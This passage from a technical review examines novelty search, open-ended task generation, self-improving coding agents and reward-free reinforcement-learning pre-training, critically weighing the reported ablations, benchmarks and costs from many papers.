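3. Have a language model write the simulated world, the reward and a test for success.
4. Ask whether the task is interesting compared with the most similar ones in the archive, and discard it if not.
5. Train an agent on the task, revise the task if the agent fails, and archive the result.

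Faldor and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system, one without the archive and one with interest removed from both the request in step 2 and the check in step 4. They converted each task's text and code into two numbers, used these to place the task on a grid, and counted the filled cells, much as MAP-Elites does. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version. They report p < 0.05, but with three runs per version, an exact form of their test could not give a value that low.

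They also counted the tasks that were suitably difficult, that the system eventually solved, and that a language model considered interesting. The full system again scored highest, over five runs. This test is partly circular, because a system that uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting is likely to do well when a language model grades it on interest.

In one run with trained agents, they learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the check in step 4 rejected only one task. Most of the effect in that run must therefore have come from asking for interesting tasks. The ablation can't confirm this, because it removed the request and the check together. In a study with 50 people, the success tests agreed with human judgements only 72.7% of the time.

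In a longer run of 200 iterations, no agents were trained and every task was assumed to be solvable. The run began with three tasks that had no moving objects, and went on to produce moving platforms, levers and deliveries. No task score influenced it, so it counts as undirected search, guided by the model's judgement of what was interesting. It shows that a language model can keep inventing different tasks for some time. The run did not test whether an agent would gain anything from learning them.

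### Keeping agents that score worse

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied an archive to programs that rewrite themselves. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The language model never changes. The parent agent analyses records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, a minimal criterion that about half of the children met.

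An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen, however low its score. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on the benchmarks SWE-bench, which uses Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They compared the system with three reduced versions.

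| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version, labelled "without open-ended exploration", has no archive and scored 27 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 24 points lower on Polyglot. It is a very weak baseline because it must continue from the damaged agent after a bad change, whereas an ordinary goal-directed search would return to the best agent. Always building on the best agent recovers 16.7 of the 27 points and 16 of the 24, so nearly two thirds of the loss comes from being unable to return to a good agent.

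The remaining 10.3 and 8 points come from branching off agents that were not the best at the time, and they are the evidence for stepping stones. The history of the best SWE-bench agent is consistent with this explanation, since two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents. However, 8 points on Polyglot is only four of the 50 tasks. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the researchers do not report one for the reduced versions. Repeating the SWE-bench experiments would be slow, since one run took about two weeks.

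The system never measures how differently two agents behave, so these ablations don't test a reward for novelty. They support keeping lower-scoring candidates and sometimes building on them, in a search that uses the task score throughout. The gains carried over to another benchmark, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scoring 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, close to the 30.7% of the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself.

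*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring an agent together with all its descendants (a clade). This resembles Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea of judging candidates by what their descendants can become.

### Rejecting near-copies

A language model often proposes nearly the same program twice, and testing the second one wastes an evaluation. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) filters proposals before running them. An embedding model turns the editable part of each program into a list of numbers, and the system compares the new program's list with those of earlier programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

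This filter is much weaker than a reward for novelty because a program that barely passes is at no disadvantage to one unlike anything before it. The filter also compares code, so two programs that do the same thing in different ways can both pass.

One of the system's rules for choosing parents also favours neglected programs:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−λ × (score − median score))) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

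The setting λ controls how strongly the score counts. For example, a high-scoring program with a first factor of 0.9 and eight offspring has a weight of 0.1. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is five times as likely to become a parent. Lange and colleagues call the second factor novelty, but it measures only how rarely the search has used a program as a parent.

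ShinkaEvolve improved on the best result of an earlier system, AlphaEvolve, at packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It needed about 150 programs, while comparable systems typically need thousands. The filter was one of several new features, including a method for choosing among language models, so this result alone does not show how much the filter contributed.

*SCOPE* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of novelty more directly, in a system that compares behaviour. A language model writes scoring functions to guide a search, and the program can check the search's real objective only 64 times per problem. The system treats two functions as different if they rank the same sample solutions differently or rely on different features. It scores novelty as novelty search does, but only functions of adequate quality compete on novelty.

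Removing behavioural novelty made the results 2.5% to 3.0% worse on two route-planning problems with 100 stops, and 5.8% to 6.3% worse with 200 stops. Ignoring quality when choosing parents had a similar effect, making results 2.8% to 6.4% worse. Novelty therefore helped here as a supplement to a search that still used the real objective to decide which functions to keep.

### Fifteen models on eight tasks

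If novelty helps, language models that produce more novel candidates might get better results. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on eight tasks. The tasks were to find short routes through 30 or 60 cities, write prompts for summarising and simplifying text, find equations for two oscillating systems, and write rules for packing two sets of items into bins. Each model ran twice per task for 30 generations, usually with ten offspring per generation, which gave about 72,000 candidates in total.

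For each task, all models started from the same candidates and used the same selection rule. The program drew parents from the top fifth by score and kept only the best candidates in its pool. A candidate's novelty was its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. The distance between routes depended on how many connections between cities they shared, while the distance between equations or between packing rules depended on their outputs.

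The researchers then looked for what predicted the best final score. They define a breakthrough as any improvement on the best score so far. Each effect below is the change in final score, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation increase in the predictor.

| Predictor, taken alone | Effect | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03, not significant | 0.1% |
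| Novelty at the start | −0.04, not significant | 0.2% |
| Model's score without any search | 0.32 | 10% |
| Rate of breakthroughs | 0.45 | 20% |

The result for breakthroughs is partly true by construction, because runs that start at the same score and improve more often will usually finish higher. The share of offspring that beat their own parents is a more informative measure, and it also predicted success strongly. Models whose offspring differed more from their parents did worse, but this association nearly disappeared after controlling for that share. Large changes seem to hurt mainly because they produce improvements less often.

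Novelty did matter under one condition. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely each generation's candidates spread out, and estimated how novelty and spread together relate to breakthroughs. Their figures imply

effect of novelty = 0.070 − 0.090 × spread

where spread is the number of standard deviations above or below average. When the search was one standard deviation more concentrated than average, the effect of novelty was 0.16. At average spread it was 0.07, and at one standard deviation above average it was −0.02. Novelty therefore helped only while the search stayed fairly localised. The same pattern held, more weakly, for breakthroughs in the following generation. All these effects are small, and whether a generation came early or late in the run mattered more.

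The researchers also intervened directly by replacing some of a model's offspring with those of another model that was about as good without search but worse at improving on parents. As the share of replacements rose, results worsened sharply for the 60-city routes and bin packing, and less consistently for summarising prompts. The researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes other things too.

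This is strong evidence against assuming that more varied proposals will improve a score-driven search, but it is not a test of novelty search. The study always selected parents by score, so a novel candidate that scored badly had little or no chance of being selected, even if it might have led to something useful. The model was also shown the parents' scores and asked for a better candidate. The study measured the novelty that happens to arise in a goal-directed search, which is like measuring how varied the robots were in Lehman and Stanley's goal-directed maze runs.

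The models tested, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3, have also been superseded. General ability isn't a safe guide to how newer models would perform with search. A mid-sized Mistral model reached a higher average score than GPT-4o with search (81.6 against 77.4), although it was clearly behind without it (42.8 against 53.3).

### Rewarding varied answers without checking them

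Training can itself reduce the variety of a model's proposals. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a model tends to settle on one approach and repeat it. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, counter this by putting a label such as "Strategy 3" before the question and rewarding answers that are specific to their label:

variety reward = Σ log(p(token | own label) / average of p(token | label) over all labels)

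The sum is over the tokens, the small pieces of text that make up an answer. Suppose there are five labels, and a token has probability 0.5 under its own label and 0.1 under each of the others. Its average probability across the labels is 0.18, so the token adds log(0.5/0.18), or about 1.02. A token that is equally likely under every label adds nothing.

In a small arithmetic puzzle, a model trained only on correctness found a right answer 79.3% of the time, whether it had one attempt or five. Adding the variety reward lowered the success rate to 39.0% with one attempt but raised it to 89.7% with five.

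Shah and colleagues then trained larger models on school mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Some runs used no reward for correctness, and these come closest in this 2026 work to a language model exploring without a task score. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often at least one of several attempts was right.

| Reward during training | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
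|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| Variety only | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Variety only, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | +4.0 | +2.4 |
| Variety and correctness | +7.0 | +3.6 |

For Qwen, rewarding variety alone worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers, though the 1.4-point gap was only seven questions. The runs without the penalty also needed a high learning rate and early stopping, and choosing such settings well usually requires looking at test scores. A smaller third model, already trained heavily for mathematics, gained 5.2 points from the correctness reward but lost 9.8 when variety was added. On a coding benchmark, the models trained for variety generally did no better than those trained without it, and the Llama version did substantially worse than the original model.

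Unlike novelty search, these runs had no archive and no stepping stones. The models could already do much of the mathematics, and rewarding variety led them to try more of the approaches they knew. Those extra approaches are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.

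## Reusing the behaviours on later tasks

The most direct test of a search without an objective is to set a task after the search ends and see whether its results make the task quicker to solve. Reinforcement learning researchers call this setup reward-free pre-training. An agent first spends a long time in an environment with no task reward, learning from a signal it computes itself. The researchers then reveal a task, give the agent a short time to adapt, and compare it with an agent that starts from scratch.

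Suppose a four-legged robot has spent a week moving around a yard, and its owner now wants it to trot to the gate. She can reuse that week in three ways:

- She can pick a behaviour, by trying everything the robot has learned and keeping whatever scores best. This takes few trials, but the result can't be better than the best stored behaviour.
- She can fine-tune, by starting from the trained network and continuing to train it with a reward for approaching the gate. This can go beyond anything the robot did before, but it takes more trials.
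- She can learn from the data, by working out what reward each recorded moment would have earned and training a new controller on those records. This needs no new trials, but only works if she can calculate the reward from the recording.

### What the agent learns from before there is a task

One kind of signal rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent may earn a reward when it fails to predict what happens next, as in curiosity, or when it reaches a state far from those it has already visited. A state is everything the agent observes at one moment, such as its joint angles and speed. A common version of the distance-based reward is

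reward(s) = Σ log(distance from s to neighbour j), summed over the k nearest neighbours of s

This closely resembles the novelty score, but it applies to every moment of a run rather than to the whole run. Maximising it approximately maximises the entropy of the visited states, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in each.

The other kind of signal gives the agent a random label at the start of each run and rewards it for behaving in a way that reveals the label. The behaviour that goes with a label is called a skill. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses the label z. DIAYN, a widely used method from 2018, gives the reward

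reward(s, z) = log q(z given s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and p is the probability of drawing that label in the first place. On average, this raises the mutual information between labels and states, which is how much the state reveals about the label. Shah and colleagues used the same idea when they rewarded a language model for answers that were specific to a strategy label.

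The agent can maximise this signal with skills that differ only trivially. With eight equally likely labels, the reward can't exceed log 8, or about 2.08, and the agent receives that whenever the discriminator is certain of the correct label. Eight skills that walk in different directions can reach this maximum, but so can eight that stand still with one knee bent at slightly different angles, once the discriminator can distinguish the angles. The agent then gains no further reward by doing anything more.

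Distance-based methods reward skills for being far apart instead of merely distinguishable. The best known is METRA, from 2023. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, describe its objective. METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a point, and treats each skill z as a direction on that map. The reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

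reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where φ may place consecutive states at most 1 apart

The intermediate terms cancel over a whole run, so the total reward is (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z. Over 200 steps, a robot that twitches between two neighbouring poses can therefore earn at most 1, while one that keeps moving into states further from its start could earn up to 200.

The same cancellation causes trouble with repetitive movement. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* that a walking robot returns to almost the same pose after every stride. If it senses its body but not its location, the first and last states look alike and the reward for walking falls to zero. If it also senses its location, the map mostly records location and records little about how the body moves.

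Park and colleagues found another problem with including location. When they trained a METRA agent from one starting point and then moved that point, the same skill label produced different routes. They also noticed that METRA stores old runs with their original labels, which become misleading because the behaviour that belongs to each label changes during training. Their method, GenDa, gives each stored run a new label that matches the direction it takes on the current map. It also removes from the controller's input whatever the map already records, which includes much of the information about location. GenDa achieved the best coverage in all their environments, including a simulated dog and fish for which the other methods found no meaningful skills.

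### The 2021 benchmark

Early studies of reward-free pre-training used different tasks and training algorithms, so their results weren't comparable. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) and four tasks for each, such as standing, running or reaching for a corner. Each agent first trained for up to two million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps with one. Its score was a percentage of what an ordinary agent achieved after training directly on the task for two million steps.

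The researchers tested eight methods that differed only in the signal used for pre-training. The best scored between 40% and 70%. When the agent could read exact positions and speeds, starting from random weights worked about as well as most of the pre-training methods. Pre-training helped more when the agent saw only camera images, probably because it had already learned to interpret them, but most scores were still 20% to 50% lower than with exact readings.

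In nine of the 18 comparisons over time, longer pre-training either didn't improve the agent's ability to adapt or made it worse. This is a serious problem for the idea that exploration gradually builds up useful abilities. Methods based on skill labels did worse overall than those that rewarded unfamiliar states or prediction errors, and no method was best for both kinds of input.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) later reported much better results on the camera version. Its agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and can practise inside it without taking steps in the real environment. The table shows the effect of each addition, averaged over the 12 tasks.

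| Agent | Pre-training without a task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | no | 17.7% |
| Ordinary agent, best 2021 method | yes | 39.0% |
| Agent with a world model | no | 28.2% |
| Agent with a world model | yes | 76.6% |
| The same, keeping only the parts likely to help | yes | 83.1% |
| The same, with planning inside the model | yes | 88.9% |
| The same, with a different exploration signal | yes | 93.6% |

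Pre-training added 21 points for the ordinary agent and 48 for the agent with a world model. Changing the exploration signal at the end added only about five points. So the main weakness of the earlier methods may have been what they kept from exploration more than how they explored.

An agent of this type has three parts that can be kept: the world model, the actor (which chooses actions) and the critic (which predicts future reward). Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model, since the body and its surroundings work the same way whatever the task is. They always discarded the critic, because it had learned to predict a reward that no longer applied. They kept the actor for the walker and the four-legged robot, whose tasks reward partial progress. They discarded the actor for the arm, because it tended to move the hand away from the starting position and could take it past the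 target.

The strongest results on this benchmark complicate the claim that undirected search finds useful behaviours. The most reusable thing the search produced was knowledge of how the environment responds, and on a third of the tasks the agent did better when it discarded the behaviours.

### Keeping the data and discarding the agent

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept only the recordings of an agent's exploration. They let the agent explore for one million steps, then calculated the reward each step would have received on a chosen task and trained a new agent on those records without further contact with the environment. For the exploration, they used the eight signals from the 2021 benchmark and, as a ninth method, purely random actions.

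Agents controlling a two-legged walker were trained either on exploratory data or on data from an agent that had been learning to stand. Across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), those trained on exploratory data scored 106% higher on average. The data from the agent learning to stand contained little about how to run or flip, so they were good for standing and poor for the other tasks. An agent trained on a mixture with only a quarter of its data from exploration did nearly as well on unfamiliar tasks as one trained entirely on exploratory data.

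Diverse data also made learning easier. When an agent learns from fixed records, it can overestimate the value of actions that the records don't include, and researchers have designed special algorithms to prevent this. On exploratory data, an ordinary algorithm usually did better than the special ones, probably because fewer actions were missing.

The benefit had limits. When a simulated cheetah had to run, the results stayed well below the best possible, probably because the explorers rarely ran fast. For the robot arm, random actions gave better data than any of the eight exploration signals. The explorers had driven the arm into positions outside the useful workspace, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point, where the targets were. Rajeswar and colleagues also found that random actions were among the better choices for the arm. A reinforcement-learning agent can thus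 explore too much for the tasks that follow, just as novelty search can leave a maze through a missing wall.

This approach also requires a reward that can be calculated from the recordings. That is easy if the reward is the robot's speed, but impossible if only a new attempt can show whether something worked.

### A guarantee against the worst task

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied what can be guaranteed about skills learned from labels when nothing is known about the later task. They described each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier moments counting for more. They assumed the reward depends only on the state.

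An invented example shows both halves of their answer. Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C, and that every possible way of dividing time among them is a mixture of these three policies:

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Each policy is the best one for some task. The best for staying in C is policy 3, which spends 30% of its time there. But maximising the mutual information between labels and states selects only policies 1 and 2, because policy 3 is too close to their average for giving it a label to increase the mutual information. The best of the learned skills for staying in C therefore spends only 5% of its time there.

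Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Every skill that such a method learns is optimal for some reward, but some rewards have no optimal skill among those learned. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, there can be up to |A|^|S| distinct optimal patterns of state visits. Barring special coincidences in the geometry, the method learns at most |S| distinct skills, and adding more labels only produces duplicates. With 100 states and four actions, that is at most 100 skills for up to about 10⁶⁰ patterns.

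The positive half concerns fine-tuning. The theorem defines the cost of adapting from a starting distribution ρ to a new reward as

cost = minimum over ρ* of [(best possible reward − reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ*, ρ)]

Here ρ* is the distribution of visits after adaptation, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The agent's penalty therefore grows both when it falls further short of the best reward and when it moves further from its starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that starting from the average distribution over the learned skills gives the lowest possible penalty under the worst-case reward, and that this penalty equals the maximum mutual information.

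In the example, the average of policies 1 and 2 spends 47.5% of its time in A, 47.5% in B and 5% in C. The distance from this average is 0.46 to policy 1 or 2 and 0.32 to policy 3, so the worst case is 0.46. An even mixture of all three policies is a worse starting point by this measure, because its distance to policy 1 is 0.50. Leaving out policy 3 therefore helps to limit the worst case, but it would be a mistake if someone wanted to pick a finished behaviour.

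The theorem shows that undirected search can be optimal in a precise sense, but only under strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, whereas a real agent changes network weights and has to learn by trial how each change affects its behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic". The guarantee also covers every possible reward, most of which nobody would ever set. These limitations may help explain why skill-label methods did comparatively badly on the 2021 benchmark despite the guarantee.

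### Training one policy to keep going everywhere

Novelty search can store each candidate's network with its archive entry, so a behaviour remains available after the search moves on. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has a single network that keeps changing, so it may visit every room of a building during training and still end up with a policy that takes it to only one of them.

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, published in June, address this directly. Their method, ROVER, trains the final policy to spread its visits over all reachable states. In the simplest case, it minimises

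Σ d(x)², summed over all states x

where d(x) is the share of time the policy spends in state x. With 100 states, this sum is 1 if the policy stays in one state, 0.5 if it divides its time between two, and 0.01 if it visits all of them equally. Unlike a reward for novelty, this target doesn't change as places become familiar, so the policy has no reason to abandon a room it has already explored.

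ROVER calculates these shares with a learned model of the environment, which predicts almost nothing for actions the agent hasn't learned about. Because the method minimises a sum, these near-zero predictions would look ideal, and the policy would favour unknown areas and neglect known ones. ROVER therefore assigns the unexplained part of each prediction to an imaginary extra state with an adjustable penalty. A low penalty encourages the policy to expand into new areas, while a high one keeps it where the model is reliable.

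Each method was trained for 250,000 steps in a U-shaped maze, then scored on how much of the floor its final policy covered in 50 runs. The table gives averages over nine trained agents per method.

| Method | Agent sees images | Agent reads position and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| ROVER | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| CIC (skill labels) | 20.5% | 82.0% |
| ICM-APT (distance to nearest neighbours) | 65.0% | 65.3% |
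| SMM (even spread of visits) | 25.2% | 60.1% |
| RND (prediction error) | 23.6% | 47.7% |
| MAXENT (entropy of visits) | 17.5% | 19.9% |

Most of the earlier methods covered less of the floor than random actions did, which supports the claim that their final policies had lost much of what the methods had found. But ROVER covered only five to seven percentage points more than random actions, so this maze was not a hard test of exploration. For the results in the right-hand column, Pratticò and colleagues also set ROVER to spread out over positions and ignore speed, which matches how they measured success.

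The differences were larger in their grid worlds, where narrow corridors connect several rooms. After pre-training with ROVER, an ordinary learning algorithm found distant goals much faster than it did from scratch. When one algorithm learned only from recorded exploration data, only ROVER's data led it to the farthest of five rooms. Another such algorithm got better results for the distant rooms with data from CIC, so the value of exploration data depends partly on the algorithm that learns from them.

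When the reward increased steadily as the agent got closer to the goal, ROVER's pre-training gave no significant advantage to agents that could read their exact state, since the reward already guided them toward the goal. Agents that saw images did benefit, apparently because they had learned during pre-training to interpret what they saw.

### Example motions for a body with many joints

Spreading out evenly works in a building, where most places are possible destinations, but it works badly for a humanoid body because nearly all its possible movements are useless. Rho and colleagues tested DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid that receives 359 measurements and controls 69 joint movements. Both methods produced disordered movement, with the arms, legs and head moving independently.

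Their remedy, Reference-Grounded Skill Discovery, appeared in October 2025 and uses 20 recorded human motions to define what counts as a meaningful difference:

1. Train an encoder that turns each body pose into a direction, so that all the poses from one recording point in nearly the same direction and different recordings point in different ones.
2. In some runs, give the agent the direction of a recorded motion and reward it for poses that the encoder places close to that direction. This teaches it to imitate.
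3. In the other runs, give it a random direction and use the same form of reward. This leads it to skills between and around the recorded ones.

Both kinds of run use DIAYN's reward, but in one of them the labels have a meaning before the agent starts to explore, so eight slightly different knee angles no longer count as eight skills.

The researchers compared the imitations with the originals using a statistical distance between sets of motions, where lower is better. For running, DIAYN scored 132, METRA 140 and the new method 9.4. The agent also learned variations that were not in the recordings. For example, the only recorded sidestep moved to the right, but the agent learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts.

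For the later tasks, Rho and colleagues froze these skills and trained a second controller to choose among them. It had to reach random goals in an arena 20 metres square, sometimes moving in any style and sometimes required to sidestep or walk backwards. Most methods succeeded nearly every time when any style was allowed, though the new method learned faster. Only the new method consistently moved in the required style when there was one. Another method reached the goals but ran forwards regardless, and a third walked backwards only if the goal was behind it.

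This is good evidence that a few examples can make skill discovery work on a body where undirected methods fail. It is weaker evidence about search without guidance, because the examples carry a great deal of information about what people find useful. The test tasks also suited the method, since sidestepping and backward movement were two of the five categories of recorded motion. A task that resembled none of the recordings, such as crawling under a table, would better test whether the skills are general. Rho and colleagues list combinations such as walking while punching as future work.

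### Learning skills while pursuing the task

An agent can keep exploring after it receives a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills from screen images while another part of it pursues the game's score.

Wayfarer learns several features of the game that change slowly as it plays. In a building, such a feature might be low in one wing and high in the other, so raising it means crossing between them. For each feature, the agent learns one skill that increases it and one that decreases it:

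reward for the "increase" skill = feature value after a few steps − feature value now

The "decrease" skill earns the same amount with the sign reversed. A clock changes slowly too, but no action can affect it, so Wayfarer also trains its features to help predict which action the agent took. This favours things the agent can control. The part that pursues the score can then choose either a single button press or a whole skill.

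Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, with 200 million frames per run. It did better overall than two established agents that also learn from a single copy of the game, and about as well as DreamerV3, which uses a world model and several copies at once. Its largest gains came in games that require long exploration. In *Private Eye*, for example, an important object is about 600 correct decisions away, and within the first 6% of training the agent learned a skill that reached it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, skills learned in the first room also worked in rooms the agent had never entered, where they let it climb down ladders and avoid enemies.

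The researchers compared Wayfarer with a version without skills at 100 million frames. The skills multiplied the median score by 2.51 and the mean by 1.21. A median over ten games depends heavily on the two middle scores, so the gain on a typical game is uncertain. The best single summary is probably the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. It rose by a factor of 1.44.

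In *Pitfall!*, Wayfarer learned impressive skills that weren't useful for scoring. It learned to cross a deadly puddle, jump over holes and travel underground, but neither it nor any of the other agents achieved a positive score. Wayfarer's skills came from a signal that ignores the score.

### Whether pre-training pays for itself

Comparisons usually give the pre-trained agent and the agent that starts from scratch the same number of steps on the task, which treats pre-training as free. If every step in the environment has a cost, pre-training pays only when

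number of later tasks × steps saved per task > steps spent on pre-training

On the 2021 benchmark, pre-training was clearly not worthwhile for a single task. The pre-trained agent used 2.1 million steps in total and reached at most about 70% of the score that direct training reached with two million. For all four tasks with one body, pre-training needed 2.4 million steps in total, compared with eight million for direct training, but its scores were still much lower.

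The agent with a world model, however, reached 93.6% of the reference score on average with the same 2.4 million steps per body. That is far fewer than the reference agent's eight million, although the reference agent was an inefficient learner. A fairer comparison would use an agent with a world model trained directly on the tasks for the same 2.4 million steps, or 600,000 per task. The 28.2% in the table comes from such an agent trained for only 100,000 steps per task, so it overstates the advantage of pre-training.

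Exploration is easiest to reuse across tasks when agents learn from recorded data. Yarats and colleagues used the same million exploratory steps for four walker tasks, or 250,000 steps per task. A fifth task would need no new steps, but it would still need computing time to train another agent and a reward that can be calculated from the records.

In grid worlds with 43 to 153 states, Pratticò and colleagues found that ROVER needed 2,800 to 10,800 steps of pre-training before its policy reliably reached at least 95% of the states. They divided this by the number of states to get 63 to 74 steps per possible goal. That figure is low only because it assumes that every state will one day be a goal. In the world with five rooms and 109 states, pre-training took 7,800 steps, or 72 per state, but for someone with four tasks that is 1,950 steps per task.

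Even the full 7,800 steps of pre-training can be worthwhile for one difficult goal. An ordinary agent trained directly for 50,000 steps to reach the fifth room had an average score of −221, where −300 means that it never arrived. About two successes in seven runs would give that average. For a goal in the second room, direct training worked every time, so pre-training could save much less.

Wayfarer largely avoids this accounting problem, because every frame it uses to learn skills also counts towards its training on the game. Its gains of 1.21 to 2.51 times therefore reflect the frames used to learn the skills, but not the extra computing needed to train three networks at once.

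None of these totals include the work of choosing settings. Laskin and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the ones that performed best, which presumably required rewards from the later tasks. Someone with a new robot would have to run similar trials or accept settings that might suit it badly. The totals also leave out the work of recording 20 human motions, although many later tasks can share the recordings.

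On this evidence, pre-training is worthwhile when many tasks share one body and environment, or when a reward is so rare that direct training seldom finds it. For a single task whose reward rises steadily towards the goal, direct training is usually the better choice.

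## Judging whether what was found is useful

A goal-directed search ends with a score for how well its best candidate meets the goal, but novelty search scores the behaviours in its archive only by how much they differ from one another. Whether any of them are useful depends on what people later want done, so judging them has to start with choosing tasks.

### Usefulness as an average over tasks

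A workable definition is

usefulness = average over tasks of (best score in the repertoire − cost of finding that behaviour)

The average is over a stated distribution of tasks, meaning the tasks that might come up and how likely each one is. Score and cost must be in the same unit. Suppose a warehouse owner values a suitable gait for her robot at €1,000 per job, and each test of a gait costs €5. One repertoire has a suitable gait for 90% of her jobs but takes 100 tests per job on average, so it is worth 900 − 500 = €400 per job. A smaller one covers 60% of the jobs but takes ten tests, so it is worth 600 − 50 = €550. If each test cost 50 cents, the larger repertoire would be worth more, at €850 against €595.

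An average can hide a disastrous failure on a rare task. If such a failure is unacceptable, performance on the worst task is a better measure, and Eysenbach and colleagues use it in their theorem about skills.

The closest published measure comes from Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*. They imagine a user who asks for a particular behaviour G and has some tolerance for a mismatch. Each stored candidate is worth

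value = quality / (range of quality) − θ × (distance from G) / (largest possible distance)

where θ runs from 0, for a user who doesn't mind a mismatch, to 1, for one who minds a great deal. Suppose one candidate has a scaled quality of 0.9 and lies at a scaled distance of 0.5 from G, while another has 0.6 and 0.1. With θ = 0.2 they are worth 0.80 and 0.58, and with θ = 1 they are worth 0.40 and 0.50, so the stricter user gets the second. The program draws many random values of G and θ, takes the best candidate for each pair, and averages the results.

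Kent and colleagues tried this on a mathematical function with six inputs and two behaviour features. After 90,000 evaluations, MAP-Elites scored 0.79 and Sobol sampling, which spreads its samples evenly over the inputs, scored 0.61. The measure's main strength is that it makes the task distribution explicit. But all its tasks share one quality score, and it treats looking up a candidate as effortless. It suits a user who knows which behaviour she wants, but not one who has a problem and doesn't know what behaviour would solve it.

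### Why the tasks cannot be left out

Suppose there are only four behaviours, and tasks differ only in which of the four pass and which fail. There are then 16 possible tasks. Whichever two behaviours the search keeps, at least one of them will pass in 12 of the 16 tasks. If all 16 tasks are equally likely, it makes no difference which two the search kept.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states that any two search algorithms that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions, so none does better than random search. Without some assumption about the tasks, a repertoire carefully collected before the task is known is no more useful than a random one with the same number of distinct candidates.

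Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems. A defender of novelty search therefore has to argue that real tasks favour the kind of variety it produces, not just that some tasks are more likely than others.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of tasks, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the tasks are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another task in the set.

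A maze with 100 squares illustrates this condition. Suppose each task is to stop in one particular square, with no credit for stopping anywhere else. Shuffling the scores changes "stop in square 12" into another task in the set, such as "stop in square 57". A repertoire that reaches 30 squares therefore passes 30% of the tasks, whether those squares are spread over the maze or clustered in one corner. Now suppose a robot earns partial credit for stopping nearby. Shuffling would scatter the high scores across the maze, and no task in the set has scores arranged that way. The theorem then no longer applies, and the spread-out repertoire does better on average. The case for an even spread therefore assumes that similar behaviours will do similarly well.

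Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation. One repertoire could therefore be better than another, but this result doesn't show which.

### What coverage leaves out

In the maze with no partial credit, coverage (the share of cells filled) equals the average score across tasks if each task requires one cell and every cell is equally likely to be required. If some cells matter more than others, a less useful repertoire can have higher coverage.

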